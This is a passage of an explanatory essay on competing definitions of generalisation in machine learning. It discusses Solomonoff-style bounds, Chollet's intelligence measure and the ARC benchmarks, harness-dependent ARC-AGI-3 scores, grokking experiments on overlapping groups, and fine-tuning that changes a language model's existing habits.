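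1. Define a universal predictor M^q, where q is the store of background information. M^q(x) is the probability that a program typed at random, with access to q, produces an output that begins with x. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, which mixes the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight.
2. Take any rival predictor with code p, and imagine giving the universal predictor access to p as well. It can now run the rival, so its loss L(M^(p,q), x) is at most a constant c more than the rival's. The constant depends only on the choice of universal computer.
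3. Define the information that p contains about x, beyond what q already provides, as the loss that access to p saves: I = L(M^q, x) − L(M^(p,q), x).
4. Combine the last two steps. The rival's loss is at least L(M^(p,q), x) − c, so

L(M^q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ I + c

Apart from the constant, a rival can therefore beat the universal predictor only by as much information as its code contains about the data. Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips and a rival's code includes the first 100. The rival loses about 900 bits, while the universal predictor loses about 1,000. The difference of 100 bits is the information the rival had in advance. Even very long code gives a rival no such advantage if it is unrelated to the flips.

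A second theorem limits how anyone could find such a rival. If someone generates the rival by running an r-bit program that can use q and random numbers, the information I will average at most about r bits. An engineer who adds 20 bits of new code can't expect to reduce the loss by much more than 20 bits. She could guess the first 100 flips correctly, but only with probability 1 in 2^100.

This gives the relative view a clearer meaning for the third reading, in which another reasonable learner would have produced a different rule. A reasonable learner would be one accessible from a stated vantage point. That definition would exclude clairvoyant learners and most logically possible functions.

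Comparison with the universal predictor can also help to decide whether a wrong rule comes from the learning method or from the information it was given. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If the universal predictor would avoid this mistake given the same information, a better general-purpose method may be possible. If it would make the same mistake, the information was insufficient, and people who judge correctly must be using something the classifier lacked.

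Nobody can run that check exactly, because no program can compute the universal predictor. The theorem also guarantees only that no realistic rival will do much better than this predictor, not that its predictions will be accurate. "Accessible" is a broad term too, since it covers short programs however long they take to run, and Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer.

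More seriously for questions of generality, the theorem holds only for this kind of loss, in which a predictor can hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. It fails if the predictor has to commit to 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of mistakes. An adversary could then make every guess wrong by working it out in advance and setting the next bit to the opposite. Either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time, although neither contains any significant information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, and leave a more general bound to future work. But both views of generality usually rely on counting right and wrong answers, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

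Earlier writers had called Solomonoff induction a "gold standard" for induction. Ebtekar and colleagues name McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg as critics of that claim, and accept that one major issue is the dependence of simplicity on the language of description. Sterkenburg describes a related argument by Herrmann against an older defence of simplicity, which showed that a learner that picks from a small set of simple hypotheses will probably predict well. Herrmann derived a parallel result for an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which picks from a small set of complicated hypotheses. The guarantee therefore came from the size of the set, not the simplicity of its hypotheses.

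Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the language problem by putting every language that an observer knows into q. This removes the need to pick one language as the simplest, but it makes the verdict depend on the observer. An observer with a large library may have access to a rival that an observer without one does not. The two could agree on everything a learner did and still disagree about whether it had an alternative.

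### Does the structure of the data matter more?

All these proposals restrict the alternatives based on the learner or the people around it. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that explaining why neural networks generalise also requires examining the data. Their main example is image classification.

Photographs have regularities that arbitrary collections of pixels lack. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, except at the edges of objects, where brightness changes abruptly. The statistics also look much the same at different scales. Batterman and Woodward cite a study of photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, in which brightness varied less at finer levels of detail, following a power law.

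Standard training seems to favour functions that change gradually. Batterman and Woodward conjecture that this preference works for images because images mostly change gradually too. They add that networks do less well on tables of data that lack this smoothness. A preference that helps with one kind of data may therefore not help with another, and we don't need a ranking of hypotheses that is right for every kind.

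The step function modulo 19 is a crude model of the same thing. Like a row of pixels crossing the edge of an object, it is flat, then jumps, then is flat again. The nearest-neighbour learner gets every unseen input right, while the learner that ranks rules by polynomial degree gets every one wrong. When the function is simply x, the results are reversed.

Batterman and Woodward's best evidence comes from networks trained on images with random labels. These networks memorised the labels but failed on new images, while networks of the same design trained on real labels generalised well. Both could represent the same functions and presumably had the same preferences among them, so the difference must come from the data. Random labels are also a small version of the uniformly random universe that Rao and colleagues described, in which no learner can expect to beat chance.

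Their evidence about *which* features of images matter is weaker. In a set of handwritten digits, they measured how often two pixels a fixed distance apart are both white, then did the same for three pixels. The three-pixel plots separated the digits distinctly better. This suggests that the useful information is in the data, but not that networks rely on it. For that, they cite other researchers' experiments, in which networks seemed to learn averages first, then relations between pairs of pixels, then more complicated relations. They describe some of these results as preliminary.

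One objection is that any feature of the data that helps learning can be redescribed as a restriction on the functions the network effectively uses. For example, a preference for functions that change gradually amounts to using a smaller class of functions. Batterman and Woodward agree that this is sometimes possible, but reply that the structure of the data affects generalisation however it is described. The results with random labels support them, because the effective restriction was the same for real and random labels, but the network generalised only with the real ones.

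A defender of the relative view can accept all this. Many functions fit the real labels of the training images, and the network's preference selects one of them. The structure of the data explains why that preference tends to select well. It also suggests a range of targets for the fourth reading, those that resemble what we find in the world. But people know that range only from the images they have examined so far, so the same doubt arises about whether the next ones will be similar.

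## Does a solution count as general if its designers built it in?

Programmers write every part of a traditional chess program by hand, including the rules of the game, a procedure for looking several moves ahead, and a formula for judging the resulting positions, which might value a rook at five pawns. The program is not trained on any games, yet it can play well from positions that are new to both it and its programmers. It is general over chess on the breadth view, but on the relative view it did not generalise, because it learned nothing.

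People who argue about this case often define generalisation as performing well on unseen data within a task. The chess program easily meets this definition, since every position is new to it. To exclude the program, the definition must also require that a system first learn from data. A critic can object that the verdict then depends on what kind of system it is, when testers could treat it as a black box and score only its inputs and outputs.

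The critic can also point out that both kinds of program take careful thought to produce. Developers write a chess program directly. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, developers designed a network, a training procedure and a simulated game, and then ran them. Each process ends with a program that plays one board game, so anyone who calls the chess program unintelligent should say the same of a network that only plays Go.

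The usual reply is that only the Go program generalised, even if both programs are general. The critic can accept this but ask why the distinction matters, since in ordinary machine learning "general" and "generalised" nearly always apply to the same programs.

### Buying skill

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task, either by writing prior knowledge into a system or by giving it unlimited training data. Testers who don't know where a system's skill came from therefore learn little from its score about how it would cope with anything new.

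Skill is better evidence of general ability in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must have used a more general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers supplied the intelligence. Chollet says people who overlook this confuse a process with the artifact it produces. His example is ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Developers who can see such puzzles in advance can work out the general form of the solution and write it into a program, so the developers solve the test rather than the program.

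Chollet therefore defines two types of generalisation:

- *System-centric generalisation* is a learning system's ability to handle situations that it has not encountered.
- *Developer-aware generalisation* is the ability of any system, learning or static, to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered.

An engineer might look at some sample images and write fixed rules for classifying them. The rules don't learn, but their performance on images the engineer hasn't seen still measures what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation. By his definition, a hand-written chess program also generalises when it plays well in positions its programmers never considered. Like defenders of the relative view, Chollet cares about where a skill came from, but he doesn't require the system itself to have learned it.

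He does require uncertainty. In his view, a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible continuation does not generalise to all boards, and a sorting program with a proof of correctness does not generalise to all lists. Nothing about the new boards or lists was in doubt. Chess has far too many continuations for a program to work through, so its programmers can't be sure that their formula for judging positions will work in a new one. On the breadth view, uncertainty makes no difference, and the tic-tac-toe program is completely general over its game. (Chollet notes that mathematicians use "generalise" differently, for extending a statement by weakening its assumptions. Krugman did something similar when he dropped the assumption of equal populations.)

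### How much of the solution is new?

Chollet also proposes a formula for how much generalisation a task requires. He calls it *generalisation difficulty*:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

- Sol is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the test.
- TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases.
- H(Sol) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs Sol.
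- H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Sol when it has TrainSol as an input.

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is roughly the share of the solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the simplest program that fits the training data.

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the training pairs are (5, 2), (9, 1) and (7, 3). Nobody can compute the length of the shortest solution in general, so this example counts instructions. The shortest training solution has one instruction, "return the first number". The full solution has three: compare the numbers, return the second if it is larger, and otherwise return the first. Someone with the training solution still needs two of these three instructions, so the difficulty is 2/3.

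This version of the formula ignores anything the system knew before training. For developer-aware generalisation, Chollet adds the system's initial state, IS, to the information available:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS) / H(Sol)

If the designers have already built in the comparison, only one instruction is missing. If they have built in the whole program, none is.

| Test pairs | Built in beforehand | Instructions still needed | Difficulty |
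|---|---|---|---|
| Either number may be larger | Nothing | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Either number may be larger | The comparison | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Either number may be larger | The whole program | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| The first number is always larger | Nothing | 0 of 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the best training solution already solves the test. Chollet concludes that such a task involves no generalisation, at least from that starting point. On the relative view, it may well involve some, because the learner could have adopted "return the first number unless it is 8", which fits all three training pairs but fails on (8, 1). Similarly, if plain x is both the target and the simplest function that fits the three observations modulo 19, the difficulty by his formula is zero no matter how many other functions fit them. The two views differ because Chollet's formula depends on whether the simplest rule that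 fits is good enough, while the relative view depends on whether the learner could have adopted a wrong one.

Like other description lengths, these numbers depend on the language. If the language had a single command for "the larger of", the full solution would be one instruction and the training solution would not help in writing it, so the difficulty would rise from 2/3 to 1. The language has a limited effect, but it matters a great deal in a task this small.

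Chollet grants that his definition may seem counter-intuitive, since many people expect the simplest rule that fits the data to generalise well. He replies that the simplest rule leaves out whatever was not needed in training, and some of that may be useful later. In his example, a program learns from two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above 0", but this fails on a third point, −0.1, which is true. A nearest-neighbour program, which is longer because it stores both points, gets it right. If the third point had been false, though, the results would have been reversed. The example therefore shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not that storing more data is generally better.

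The difficulty then goes into Chollet's measure of intelligence. Leaving out the weights and averages, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the initial system already contains, and experience is the relevant new information it gains in training, measured on the same scale. If designers write the whole solution into a chess program, priors are 1, experience is 0 and the developer-aware difficulty is 0, so the program's contribution is zero however well it plays.

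This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's informal definition, under which the same program can show developer-aware generalisation. The definition concerns new situations, but a good hand-written program can handle a new position without needing the new solution parts that the formula measures.

### Puzzles with one accepted answer

Chollet accepts built-in knowledge in principle. He thinks people learn quickly because they are born with some, and he wants tests to assume that everyone who takes them has the same built-in knowledge. His list of that knowledge comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, and covers basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and the geometry of space.

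His puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), are supposed to require no other knowledge. Each gives a few pairs of coloured grids as examples, and the solver must produce the matching output for a new grid. In a made-up puzzle, every example input has one red square, and every output fills that square's row with red. The new grid has one blue square. The rule "fill the row with the square's colour" gives a blue row, and the rule "fill the row with red" gives a red one. Both rules fit the examples, but the puzzle accepts only one output.

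ARC puzzles therefore have one accepted answer and many rules that fit the examples. On the relative view, a solver who reliably finds the accepted answers has generalised. But the blue row is correct partly because the puzzle's designer chose it, expecting other people to find it natural too.

People largely agree with the designers about the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, and together solved all of them. In the second version, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle the organisers kept. But a solver with different preferences could fit every example and still get the answers wrong. Chollet accepts that systems with less built-in knowledge than the test assumes will be at a disadvantage.

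### One model, two scores

The third version replaces the grids with games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes environments in which an AI system has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, no leading model scored above 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The score for each level was the number of human actions divided by the number of AI actions, squared and capped at 1. A system that took 100 actions where the human standard was 10 would therefore score 1%, so this method discourages blind trial and error.

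A model plays these games through a *harness*, software that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers. In September 2026, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differed greatly between harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

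The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but comparing the same settings gives much the same picture:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with no reasoning beat the Standard harness with maximum reasoning by 34 points. It also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol used the Standard harness.

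A more recent result has the same problem. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% and that ARC Prize confirmed the score, but it does not name the harness. The gain over GPT-6 Astra would be 37 points with the Standard harness and 0.1 points with the Provider Adapter.

Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, had suggested a test in July for whether designers have built in the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings available to all of a provider's customers. He was responding to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which used memory features similar to the Provider Adapter's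 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The adapter seems acceptable by his test, because it improves the model's memory without telling it how to play.

Other harnesses contain much more. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which a hand-crafted harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. The designers had apparently solved much of the first game themselves, as with the chess program, and their strategies did not transfer.

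*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness in which the solution is only partly built in. Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check that program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The designers supplied this method for discovering rules, but the model still had to discover them. Schema scored about 99% with two Claude models, without any change to the models. Zeng and colleagues reported this score themselves, on the public games, and ARC Prize has not verified it. They also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the higher score.

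On the breadth view, each score measures the whole system that played. Astra with the Provider Adapter handles these games better than Astra with the Standard harness, so it is the more general system on these games. The comparison is approximate, because a slow solution earns partial credit here, while the breadth formula counts each case as right or wrong. OpenAI made the related argument in July that benchmarks always measure a model together with its technical setup.

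On the relative view, the gap between the scores need not mean that the designers did more of the generalising. Neither harness gives the model the rules of a game, so it has to reject wrong rules as it plays. The harnesses differ in how much evidence the model retains. Suppose it discovers that yellow tiles are deadly but leaves this out of its notes. Fifty moves later, "yellow tiles are safe" may again fit all the evidence it has kept. Better memory would then help the model eliminate wrong rules without giving it the right one. With the hand-crafted harness, by contrast, the designers supplied strategies that the model would otherwise have had to find.

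Designers can also build in knowledge through training, where it is harder to detect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, but its gain over an earlier Claude model was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the earlier model. Training on similar games would explain this, but the Witness results can't show what the training data contained.

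### Does the learner need the credit?

Someone who holds the breadth view can accept all these distinctions and reply that they concern who deserves credit for the solution, not how general it is. If designers hard-code a correct rule, they deserve the credit, but the rule works in as many cases as it would if the system had learned it.

Chollet's formal scheme makes a similar separation. An *intelligent system* produces a *skill program*, and only the skill program is tested. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it. In these terms, a chess program and a trained Go network are both skill programs, the first produced by programmers and the second by a training procedure. The breadth view applies naturally to skill programs, and the relative view to whatever produced them. Chollet uses "generality" for a broad ability to handle entirely new tasks,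 so he would not call either program general.

He also accepts that performance on a task is a good measure if people only want the task done as first specified. The origin of a solution matters more when the task may change. If a new rule let knights move three squares forward, programmers would have to change the chess program. A trained network that could no longer learn would also need help, even though it had generalised during training. A system that could still learn could adapt to the new rule, and on the breadth view its advantage would appear once the reference domain included games with changed rules.

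## What do networks learn when the training data fit two rules?

In the best-known run that Power and colleagues reported, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It fitted nearly all its training cells within 1,000 steps, but its answers in the hidden cells were hardly better than guesses for the first 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only after about a million. Power and colleagues called this late success *grokking*.

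The delay grew as the training data covered less of the table. One table was for S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. When the network had 25% to 30% of this table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median training time by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make training between five and eight times as long. Networks could also fill in the hidden cells for some unusual rules, such as dividing x by y if y is odd and subtracting y from x if y is even.

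*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains a network on a random 40% of the S5 table and tests it on the other 8,640 cells. Every rearrangement in the test also appears in training and only the combinations are new, so the paper concludes that a network can pass only by learning how the rearrangements combine.

Memorising the training cells is a weak alternative because it doesn't determine what goes in the hidden cells, though a defender of the relative view can still count it as one. When the training cells are a random 40% of the table, there is only one orderly rule that anyone would propose for completing it, so the experiment can't show how a network comes to one orderly rule instead of another. To show that, the experimenters have to choose training cells that fit two such rules.

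### Two groups that share part of a table

In a small example, each element is a number on a three-hour clock (0, 1 or 2) paired with a switch that is on or off, which makes six elements. The plain rule combines two elements by adding their numbers, and the result's switch is on if exactly one of the two switches was on. The twisted rule treats the switches the same way, but if the first element's switch is on, it subtracts the second number instead of adding it.

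The two rules agree whenever the first switch is off or the second number is 0, which covers 24 of the 36 cells. They differ, for example, on 1 with its switch on followed by 1 with its switch off, where the plain rule gives 2 and the twisted rule gives 0. A network trained only on the 24 shared cells has no evidence about which rule determines the other 12.

Each rule makes the six elements into a *group*, a set with an associative rule for combining its members in which every member has an inverse. Researchers built larger pairs of groups in the same way and trained networks on exactly the cells where the two groups agree. Their main experiment replaced the clock numbers with the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The plain rule then gives the group A5 × Z2. The twisted rule, which exchanges two of the objects' labels in the second rearrangement whenever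 the first switch is on, gives the group S5. The groups agree in 7,920 of the 14,400 cells, or 55%. The first switch is off in 7,200 of these cells, and exchanging the labels makes no difference in the other 720.

The researchers trained 100 networks on all the shared cells, varying only the random starting weights. They ran the same kind of experiment with other pairs of groups.

| Plain group | Twisted or rival group | Cells in common | What the networks learned |
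|---|---|---|---|
| A5 × Z2 | S5 | 55% | Plain about 6%, S5 about 4%, neither about 90% |
| A4 × Z2 | S4 | about 58% | Plain 0.5%, S4 6.5%, neither 93% |
| Z48 × Z2 | Z48 with a twist | 75% | Only ever the plain group |
| Z50 × Z2 | Z100 | 51% | Never either group |

About 90 of the 100 networks in the main experiment memorised the shared cells without completing either group. They were held back by which cells they had rather than by how many. They had 55% of the table, and a random 40% is normally enough for a network to learn S5. When the researchers trained networks on a random 60% of the shared cells, only a third of the whole table, every network filled in the rest of the shared cells correctly, and some went on to complete one of the groups.

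These networks are a much better example for the relative view than the usual ones. Networks with the same design, training method and data learned two different orderly rules, so each rule was an alternative in a fairly strong sense. The difficulty is that the training was unreliable. If S5 is the correct table, about four networks got every cell right, but the same training produced the other group about as often and usually produced neither. On the relative view, then, those four networks succeeded by luck, even though their tables are perfect.

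On the breadth view, the four networks are fully general over the S5 table. The networks that learned the plain group are right in 55% of its cells, and a network that had memorised the shared cells and guessed the rest would be right in about 55.4%. Counting correct cells therefore can't distinguish a network with an orderly but wrong rule from one with no rule. The experiment also can't establish which group is the target, because that depends on the experimenters and not on the training cells.

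For the pair built on Z48, by contrast, networks learned only one of the two rules. The elements are the numbers from 0 to 47, each with a switch. The plain rule, which the networks learned, adds the numbers modulo 48. The twisted rule adds a further 24 if the first switch is on and the second number is odd. The researchers' intuition was that the plain rule is much simpler because the order of the two elements makes no difference. The twisted rule fitted every training cell, but it was not an alternative if an alternative has to be a rule that another random seed would have produced.

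We can conclude less from the failure with Z100. The overlap would be 51% if the elements are the numbers from 0 to 99 and the two rules are ordinary addition modulo 100 and the same addition without a carry from one block of 50 to the next. For example, 30 + 40 is 70 under the first rule and 20 under the second. The rules then agree on exactly the sums that need no carry. In that case, 0 would be the answer in only 2 of the training cells and 49 would be the answer in 100. The researchers suspected that such uneven answers stopped the networks from learning either group. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about what networks do when two rules fit.

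### Did the networks prefer the simpler group?

Only about ten of the first 100 networks succeeded, too few to tell whether they favoured S5 or its rival. The researchers therefore trained 10,000 smaller networks on the cells shared by S4, the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and A4 × Z2. Networks that learned S4 outnumbered those that learned A4 × Z2 by 13 to 1, too large a difference to put down to chance.

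They then looked for a measure of simplicity that would predict the result. Besides each network's final training loss (how far its outputs were from the ideal ones) and the overall size of its weights, they estimated the *local learning coefficient*, λ. Suppose we change a trained network's weights slightly and ask what share of the nearby settings are almost as good, with a loss at most ε worse. For small ε, this share shrinks roughly in proportion to

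ε^λ

Halving ε cuts the share by a factor of about 1,000 if λ is 10, but only by a factor of 4 if λ is 2. A low λ therefore means that the solution does not depend on precise weights, which is one sense in which a solution can be simple.

As expected, networks that learned S4 tended to have lower losses, smaller weights and a lower λ. Those that learned A4 × Z2 tended to have a higher loss and a higher λ, though both were still lower than was typical of networks that learned neither group. But many networks that learned neither group also had a low loss and a low λ. The researchers speculated that some of these had found another simple rule that nobody had identified. The final loss and λ were also so closely correlated that the experiment could not show which of them mattered.

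A measure based on the groups themselves did no better. The researchers had guessed that networks would favour groups that break down into smaller matrices. One version of their formula adds up the cubes of the matrices' sizes, which gives 60 for A4 × Z2 and 64 for S4. The lower total predicts that networks will favour A4 × Z2, but they rarely learned it.

The networks' preference for S4 is real, but nobody has explained it. They had an inductive bias, which was strong in the S4 experiment, but nobody could have confidently predicted it from either of the two obvious ideas about simplicity. The explanation for the Z48 result doesn't apply either, because the order in which elements are combined matters in both of the S4 experiment's groups. The lack of an explanation is a problem for anyone who hopes to defend the relative view by saying that a good learner prefers the simpler rule.

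### When was the outcome settled?

Training was deterministic because every step used all the training cells, so in one sense the starting weights determined which group a network would learn. To get a more informative answer, the researchers went back to various points in a network's training, changed its weights slightly at random and trained it again from there. Early in training, these changes could lead the network to learn a different group. This effect disappeared well before the network's answers in the hidden cells showed which group it would learn.

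In one run, the network's answers moved briefly towards A5 × Z2 around the 600th pass through the data and then returned to S5. Small changes to the weights made more difference at that point than just before.

This suggests a more practical reading of "could have settled on another rule" than the four discussed earlier. At a given stage of training, a learner has an alternative if a small disturbance would lead it to another rule. A deterministic learner can meet this condition, and researchers can test for it. But a network could have an alternative in the 100th pass and none by the 1,000th.

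Networks can lose a rule even after fully learning it. The researchers first trained networks on random cells from S5 until they had learned the whole group, then continued training them on only the cells shared with A5 × Z2. About 7% partly lost S5 while staying perfect on the shared cells, and a few of these later recovered it. When the researchers swapped the groups, 8% lost A5 × Z2. The extra training contained no evidence against either rule, but it lacked the earlier evidence against other rules.

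On the breadth view, a network becomes less general when it loses part of S5 and more general again if it recovers that part. It is harder to say on the relative view whether the network that recovered S5 generalised once, twice or not at all.

### Brackets and colours

Researchers have found similar differences between networks on a task unrelated to groups. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trains networks to sort strings of brackets. A network can get every training string right by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or by checking that the brackets nest properly. Six strings have two brackets of each kind, but only `()()` and `(())` are properly nested. The other four, such as `)()(`, are discriminating inputs, and a training set that leaves out strings like these fits both rules.

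All the networks in the study were perfect on new strings of the kind they had trained on, so their generalisation gap was zero and, by the traditional definition, they generalised equally well. On strings that discriminate between the two rules, they behaved very differently from one another, though separately trained networks tended to cluster around a few systematic rules.

Whether the counting rule was a realistic alternative also depended on the type of network. In the same kind of setting, *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* found that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, consistently learned the nesting rule, while transformers varied with the random seed and the training settings. The LSTMs are a real case of the problem with perfect reliability, because they always learned the same rule. If an alternative has to come from another seed,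 the LSTMs had none.

A network may learn a rule that researchers haven't considered. In a maze experiment, agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. When they later had to choose between an object with the right colour and one with the right shape, they seemed to prefer colour. Other researchers trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents were detecting the object through one particular colour channel of the image, a rule that few people would have listed as a natural alternative to colour or shape. Retraining with a different seed could change the preference.

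### Keeping time beyond the training range

The experiments so far used tasks with yes-or-no answers or a fixed list of symbols. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked at networks whose activity unfolds over time. Their simplest case has only two neurons, with activities x that change according to

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x)

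where W contains the four connection strengths that training can adjust. The network starts at (1, 0), and the task is to be at (0, 1) at time 10. From 10,000 random starting points, training produced qualitatively different solutions. Some networks settle near the target. Others keep circling near it, and still others pass through it and slowly fade to zero. All of them do what the task requires at time 10, but the task leaves open what happens afterwards.

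Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks on each of three harder tasks that neuroscientists use with animals. Each network had 20 to 50 units. In the first task, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and, between 20 and 50 steps later, a "Set" pulse. It must then wait for the same length of time and produce a "Go" pulse. In the second, it must indicate, after a delay, which of two pulses was stronger. In the third, it must compare two lengths of time.

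Networks with the same training settings solved the timing task in different ways. In one network, the activity follows a nearly circular path after Ready and moves to a separate region after Set. Another network uses a single path for both waits. This path leads to the Go pulse even without Set, which only moves the network to another point along it. Both networks give the right output when the gap between Ready and Set is 20 to 50 steps. If the gap is much longer, the second network produces its Go pulse before Set arrives.

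Of the 400 networks trained on this task, 93% belonged to one of four types. Turner and colleagues sorted them by simplifying each network's activity into a diagram of its states and the inputs that move it between them. When they tried to predict a network's type from its activity on training inputs, the predictions scored 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the types were particularly hard to tell apart because they differ only in what the network does after the Go pulse.

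These results distinguish two ways networks can vary. Some networks differ in their inner workings but always produce matching outputs, like the clock and pizza networks. Others produce matching outputs only within the training range, and only these provide consistent alternatives. Turner and colleagues found both kinds, and could tell them apart only by using longer or stronger inputs.

On the breadth view, the networks are equally general over gaps of 20 to 50 steps, but may not be over gaps of 20 to 100. Comparing them over the wider range would require knowing what share of the longer gaps each type gets right. The study instead grouped the networks by their pattern of responses, so it shows how they differ but does not rank them by breadth.

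The most useful finding for the relative view is that the range of solutions depends on both the type of network and the task. Turner and colleagues repeated the timing task with two other types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. The most common solution among the GRUs never appeared in any of the 400 simpler networks. On another task, which required the network to add up one of two inputs depending on the context, networks differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues conjecture that some tasks leave less freedom because they require an informative output at every moment, while the timing task required one only at the end.

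### Language models that already follow one of the rules

The networks above started from random weights. A language model already has habits when its later training begins, and one of the two rules that fit the data may be among them. Researchers tested whether further training would leave such a habit in place, mostly using a 235-billion-parameter version of the Qwen language model.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on prompts that each contained a question and a tag asking for an answer in English. Before this training, the model already followed the rule "answer in the language of the tag", but the rule "always answer in English" fits these prompts equally well. The researchers then gave the model a tag asking for Spanish. If it answered in English, it had switched to the second rule, even though the first was correct on every training example.

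They did this for many pairs of behaviours and with four types of training. In *self-distillation*, a model trains on its own earlier answers. In what they called *off-policy fine-tuning*, it imitates another model's answers. The other two were forms of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Imitating another model replaced the initial behaviour more often than the other three types did, but all four could replace it. The other model normally obeyed tags too, so the trained model had not learned the new behaviour by copying that model.

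How often the initial behaviour survived depended heavily on the training prompts, as the experiments with language tags show:

| Tags in training | Tag in the test | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | Answered in English |
| Spanish | English | Followed the tag |
| English, French or German | Spanish | Followed the tag |
| English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | Answered in some form of English |

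With three distinct languages in training, "always answer in English" no longer fits the data. Other alternatives to following the tag do, such as "follow the tag unless it says Spanish", but the model didn't adopt one. With three kinds of English, "always answer in English" still fits. A model trained on English tags kept to English, whereas a model trained on Spanish tags still switched to English when asked. The researchers suggested this was because Qwen had seen far more English, but found the explanation unsatisfying.

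Prompts that listed both options and then a flag to select one were especially likely to lead to the change. One such prompt was an instruction to write like a seven-year-old if a number was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise. After training with only low numbers, the model nearly always wrote like a seven-year-old, whatever the number. Other results were hard to explain. A model trained to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked to, but one trained to mention plants kept mentioning plants when asked for animals.

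A simple model shows how training can remove a habit without any evidence against it. Suppose the output is

w₁x + w₂f

where f is a flag. At the start w₂ is 3, and f is 0 in every training case. The training data then place no constraint on w₂, and a penalty on large weights will gradually shrink it to 0. The model ends up ignoring the flag. The researchers offered an explanation of this type for their results with flags, but noted a gap in it. If training wears away whatever it doesn't use, it should also have worn away a great many other abilities, and most of those survived.

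One critic suggested that training a model on text it would not have written may weaken its general ability to follow instructions, and that ignoring the language tag could be just one symptom. The researchers responded by counting a change only if the model also kept more than 90% of its original performance on tests of hard reasoning, instruction-following and general knowledge. Under this stricter condition, self-distillation looked more effective than before, and their other main conclusions stayed the same. This makes the critic's explanation less likely for the cases that still count, though a model could lose some ability to follow instructions and remain above the 90% threshold.

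On the relative view, these are the clearest cases of a learner with an alternative, because the model switched from one consistent rule to another. When the model kept following the tag, it may have kept a rule it already had rather than learned one, in which case the new training would get no credit on the relative view. On the breadth view, only the model's answers before and after training matter. If the reference domain includes Spanish tags and users want those tags obeyed, training on English tags made the model less general without changing its score on the training prompts.

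The experiments can't show how often training does this in general, because the researchers didn't choose their pairs of behaviours at random. They also doubt that any short theory will explain which ones change.

### Choosing between ready-made policies

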